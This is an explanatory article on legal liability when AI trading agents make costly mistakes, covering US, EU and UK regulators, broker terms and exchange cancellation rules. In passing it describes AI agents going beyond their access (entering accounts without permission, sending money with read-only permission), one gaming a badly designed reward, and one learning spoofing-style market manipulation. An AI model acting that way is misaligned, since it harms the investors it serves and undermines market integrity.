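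The Act's high-risk duties don't yet apply. Sweden's financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, is preparing to inspect financial firms' AI systems once they apply, according to Realtid's *Småspararna lämnar över kontrollen av aktieportföljen till AI*. But nobody has a duty to supervise the agents that private investors build for themselves. The Act's duties for organisations that use AI also exclude people who use it for personal, non-professional purposes, which would normally include managing their own savings.

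### What regulators said in 2026

FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, named autonomous agents as a concern in its 2026 report. According to Finder's summary, a badly designed reward could lead an agent to make decisions that harm the investor. FINRA expects firms to have a framework for supervising these tools and managing their risks. Its rules apply to AI in the same way as to any other technology.

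On 23 June 2026, Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee, wrote to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, about brokers that let AI agents trade for retail customers (Foster and Sherman, 2026). Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026) reports eight signatories, all Democrats, so the letter did not come from the whole committee, although Finder suggests it did.

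*Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026) reports that the signatories asked what legal responsibilities brokers, AI developers and the agents themselves have, and whether existing securities law is sufficient. The question about the agents is the easiest to answer, because an AI agent isn't a legal person and so can't owe a duty or pay compensation.

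The letter contained 13 questions and asked for answers by 31 July. The blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) reports that a search on 13 August found no public reply, and Finder knew of none either. The market-access rule remains in force, but without a public answer, brokers have to work out how it applies to agents.

British regulators have also added little specific to trading agents. The Financial Conduct Authority's Mills Review, published in July, discussed AI agents in financial services but did not directly address agentic trading, according to Adoni.

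In May 2024, ESMA stated that firms using AI to serve retail clients must still follow the existing investment rules and act in each client's best interest (Markets Media, *ESMA Provides Guidance on AI in Investment Services*, 2024). The statement also covers employees who use outside AI tools without their managers' knowledge (CMS, *ESMA issues first formal guidance on use of AI*). A bank therefore can't avoid its duties by leaving the choice of AI tools to its staff.

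### Who had a duty to stop the order

A broker that recommends an investment to an American retail customer must act in that customer's best interest. In the example, the broker recommended nothing, because the customer's own agent chose the trade. The law is less clear when the broker supplies the agent, as Robinhood has done since September. If that agent suggests a stock, the customer could argue that the broker recommended it.

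The agent's developer has few duties specific to trading. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists a notice on registering people who design or significantly modify algorithmic trading strategies, but the requirement covers only people associated with brokerage firms. Someone who just publishes a trading agent on GitHub doesn't need to register under that requirement. The EU's new product liability directive covers software, but it compensates only for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it doesn't cover a trading loss alone.

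| Party | Duties that apply | Where no duty clearly applies |
|---|---|---|
| Broker | Limit credit, price and order size where the market-access rule applies; supervise its business | Check that an order matches what the customer told an outside agent |
| Customer | Pay for authorised trades; avoid market manipulation | Test the agent or watch it trade |
| Agent developer | Keep its contracts and avoid misleading customers | Build in spending limits, testing or a kill switch |
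| Model provider | In the EU, document general-purpose models and manage the systemic risks of the most capable ones | Prevent a particular bad trade by a customer's agent |

The mistake in the example falls into the last column for all four parties. The broker knew the order's size but may not have known the instruction, while the customer knew the instruction but didn't see the order before it went out. The developer could have used ordinary code to check the order against the instruction, but no trading rule clearly required the developer to do so.

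### What the brokers' and banks' terms say

Robinhood told Adoni that customers are "solely responsible" for how their agents are built and what those agents do. According to Finder's review of the company's disclosures, Robinhood doesn't control, supervise or audit the agents that customers connect. In the example, the customer would therefore pay the full $1,818.

According to Finder, four other companies also leave the risk of investment decisions with the customer. Public requires customers to check an agent's instructions before turning the agent on. Webull accepts no liability for losses from automated or AI-directed decisions, and its disclosures don't mention a separate account that would limit how much money an agent can access. Coinbase Advisor is registered as a fiduciary, which means it must act in the client's interest, but its terms make customers fully responsible for their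 own trading.

These terms don't cancel a broker's legal duties. American securities law voids any contract in which a customer waives a firm's obligation to obey the law's rules, so the SEC could still act against a broker that had no size limits. But a penalty paid to the SEC doesn't automatically compensate the customer. The customer would have a better claim if the broker had caused the loss, for example by executing one order twice.

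Insurance doesn't cover the loss either. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) protects up to $500,000 per customer, including up to $250,000 in cash, when a broker fails and assets are missing. It doesn't pay when a solvent broker carries out an unwanted order or when an investment loses value.

Under terms similar to Robinhood's, Wells Fargo and Citi hold customers responsible for mistakes by agents the customers have allowed into their accounts, according to Blaze Media (2026). The main difference is how the agent gets access. Robinhood provides an official connection and a separate account, so the customer decides in advance how much money the agent can lose. Many of the agents that American banks have found in customers' accounts apparently logged in with the customers' passwords. An agent with a password may be able to reach everything in the account, and sharing the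 password may also break the bank's terms.

Other agents seemed to have entered accounts without permission, so the bank's terms may not decide who pays. American law limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised electronic payments, and a bank can't remove that protection by contract. But a payment generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave someone else the means to make it. Courts would have to decide how this applies to an AI agent, especially one that had permission to read the balance but sent money. No comparable limit protects a customer whose agent buys too many shares.

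A company can also refuse to deal with agents. According to Blaze Media, Amazon has blocked outside shopping agents and United Airlines has blocked unauthorised agents from booking flights. A passenger relying on an agent to rebook a cancelled flight would then have to do it in person.

### When an exchange cancels a trade

An exchange can cancel a completed trade if it is clearly erroneous. American exchanges judge this mainly by comparing the trade's price with a reference price, usually that of the last trade before it. For a share priced at $25 or less, the two prices must usually differ by at least 10% during the regular trading day and 20% outside it. Brokers normally have to request a review within 30 minutes.

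The customer in the example paid $20.02 for shares that were trading at $20.02, so the exchange would let the trade stand. The mistake was in the quantity, and the seller could not have known about it. If the agent had paid $23 outside regular hours, the price would have been about 15% too high, which is still below the 20% minimum. During the regular day, the price bands described earlier block most trades in listed shares at prices that far from the market, so exchanges rarely need to cancel them.

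After the flash crash of May 2010, exchanges cancelled trades priced at least 60% above or below the 2:40 p.m. price. An investor who had sold a share for $15 got it back if it was priced at $40 at 2:40, but one who had sold the same share for $17 did not. After Knight Capital's error in 2012, exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, although the firm had built up unwanted positions in 154.

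A cancellation can also leave an agent owing shares it doesn't have. Suppose an agent had bought 100 of those shares at $15 and resold them at $38. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the agent has to buy another 100 shares to cover the sale. Its software therefore has to process cancellations as well as completed trades, or its record of holdings will be wrong.

EU law requires exchanges to be able to cancel, change or correct trades in exceptional cases. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* sets out their other organisational duties. Usually, no authority can do the same for a transfer on a public blockchain. When Lobstar Wilde gave away its tokens, only the recipient could have returned them.

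### Whether technology-neutral rules are enough

One side argues that the existing rules work because they apply to orders and firms, whatever made the decision. A cap of $2,500 blocks an order for $18,018 whether a person, a fixed program or an AI model chose it. Knight Capital and Citigroup lost money because they lacked effective limits, and rules about AI would not have helped either firm. Sophie Gerber, who runs an Australian company that handles regulatory reporting, told Adoni that if you give an agent permission, you are responsible for its actions "as though you did it yourself". On this view, an exception for agents would let people avoid responsibility by automating their decisions.

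Others argue that many of these rules assume a human decision-maker or a predictable program. After three Russian brokers opened their platforms to AI agents, a columnist in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti wrote in September that liability law works when someone can point to a specific action by a person or an algorithm. If nobody can explain how a model reached its decision, it is hard to tell an honest error from a firm's failure to supervise. The columnist also doubts that a customer's approval solves the problem, because customers can approve trades they don't understand.

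Some laws against market manipulation depend on the trader's intent. In American law, spoofing requires an intention to cancel the order before it executes. If an agent learns through trial and error that cancelled orders move prices in its favour, a prosecutor may struggle to show that any person intended it. EU law can also treat orders as manipulation because they give a false signal, whatever their purpose. Technology-neutral rules can therefore cover agents if they address the effect of an order instead of the trader's state of mind.

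The EU regulation requires firms to record who changed their software, when, and who approved the change. If an AI company updates a model that an investment firm reaches over the internet, the firm's agent can behave differently even though the firm's own code hasn't changed. The firm remains responsible, but it can meet its duty only if it learns about the update and tests the agent again.

The case for relying on existing rules is strongest when an order is large enough to threaten the broker or the market. It is much weaker when a customer loses $1,818 without breaching any limit, or when thousands of agents each place a small order at the same time. Better compliance would not prevent either problem, because each order passes its own check. Regulators also cannot assume that developers will fill the gap, because many of the options-trading systems that Wang and Saxena examined enforce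 no limit outside the AI model.

Aristidou expects that the first question in a lawsuit may be whether anyone can reconstruct what happened. The parties would need the customer's instruction, the data the agent received, the version of the agent that acted, and any warnings or blocks from the broker. These records may be spread across the customer's computer, the AI company and the broker. She predicts that future rules will require logs that reveal tampering and credentials that identify each agent.

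Robinhood says its support staff can compare what a customer asked an agent to do with what the agent did. In the example, they would see an instruction to spend $900 and an order for $18,018. Under Robinhood's terms, the customer would still bear the loss even after staff confirmed the mistake.
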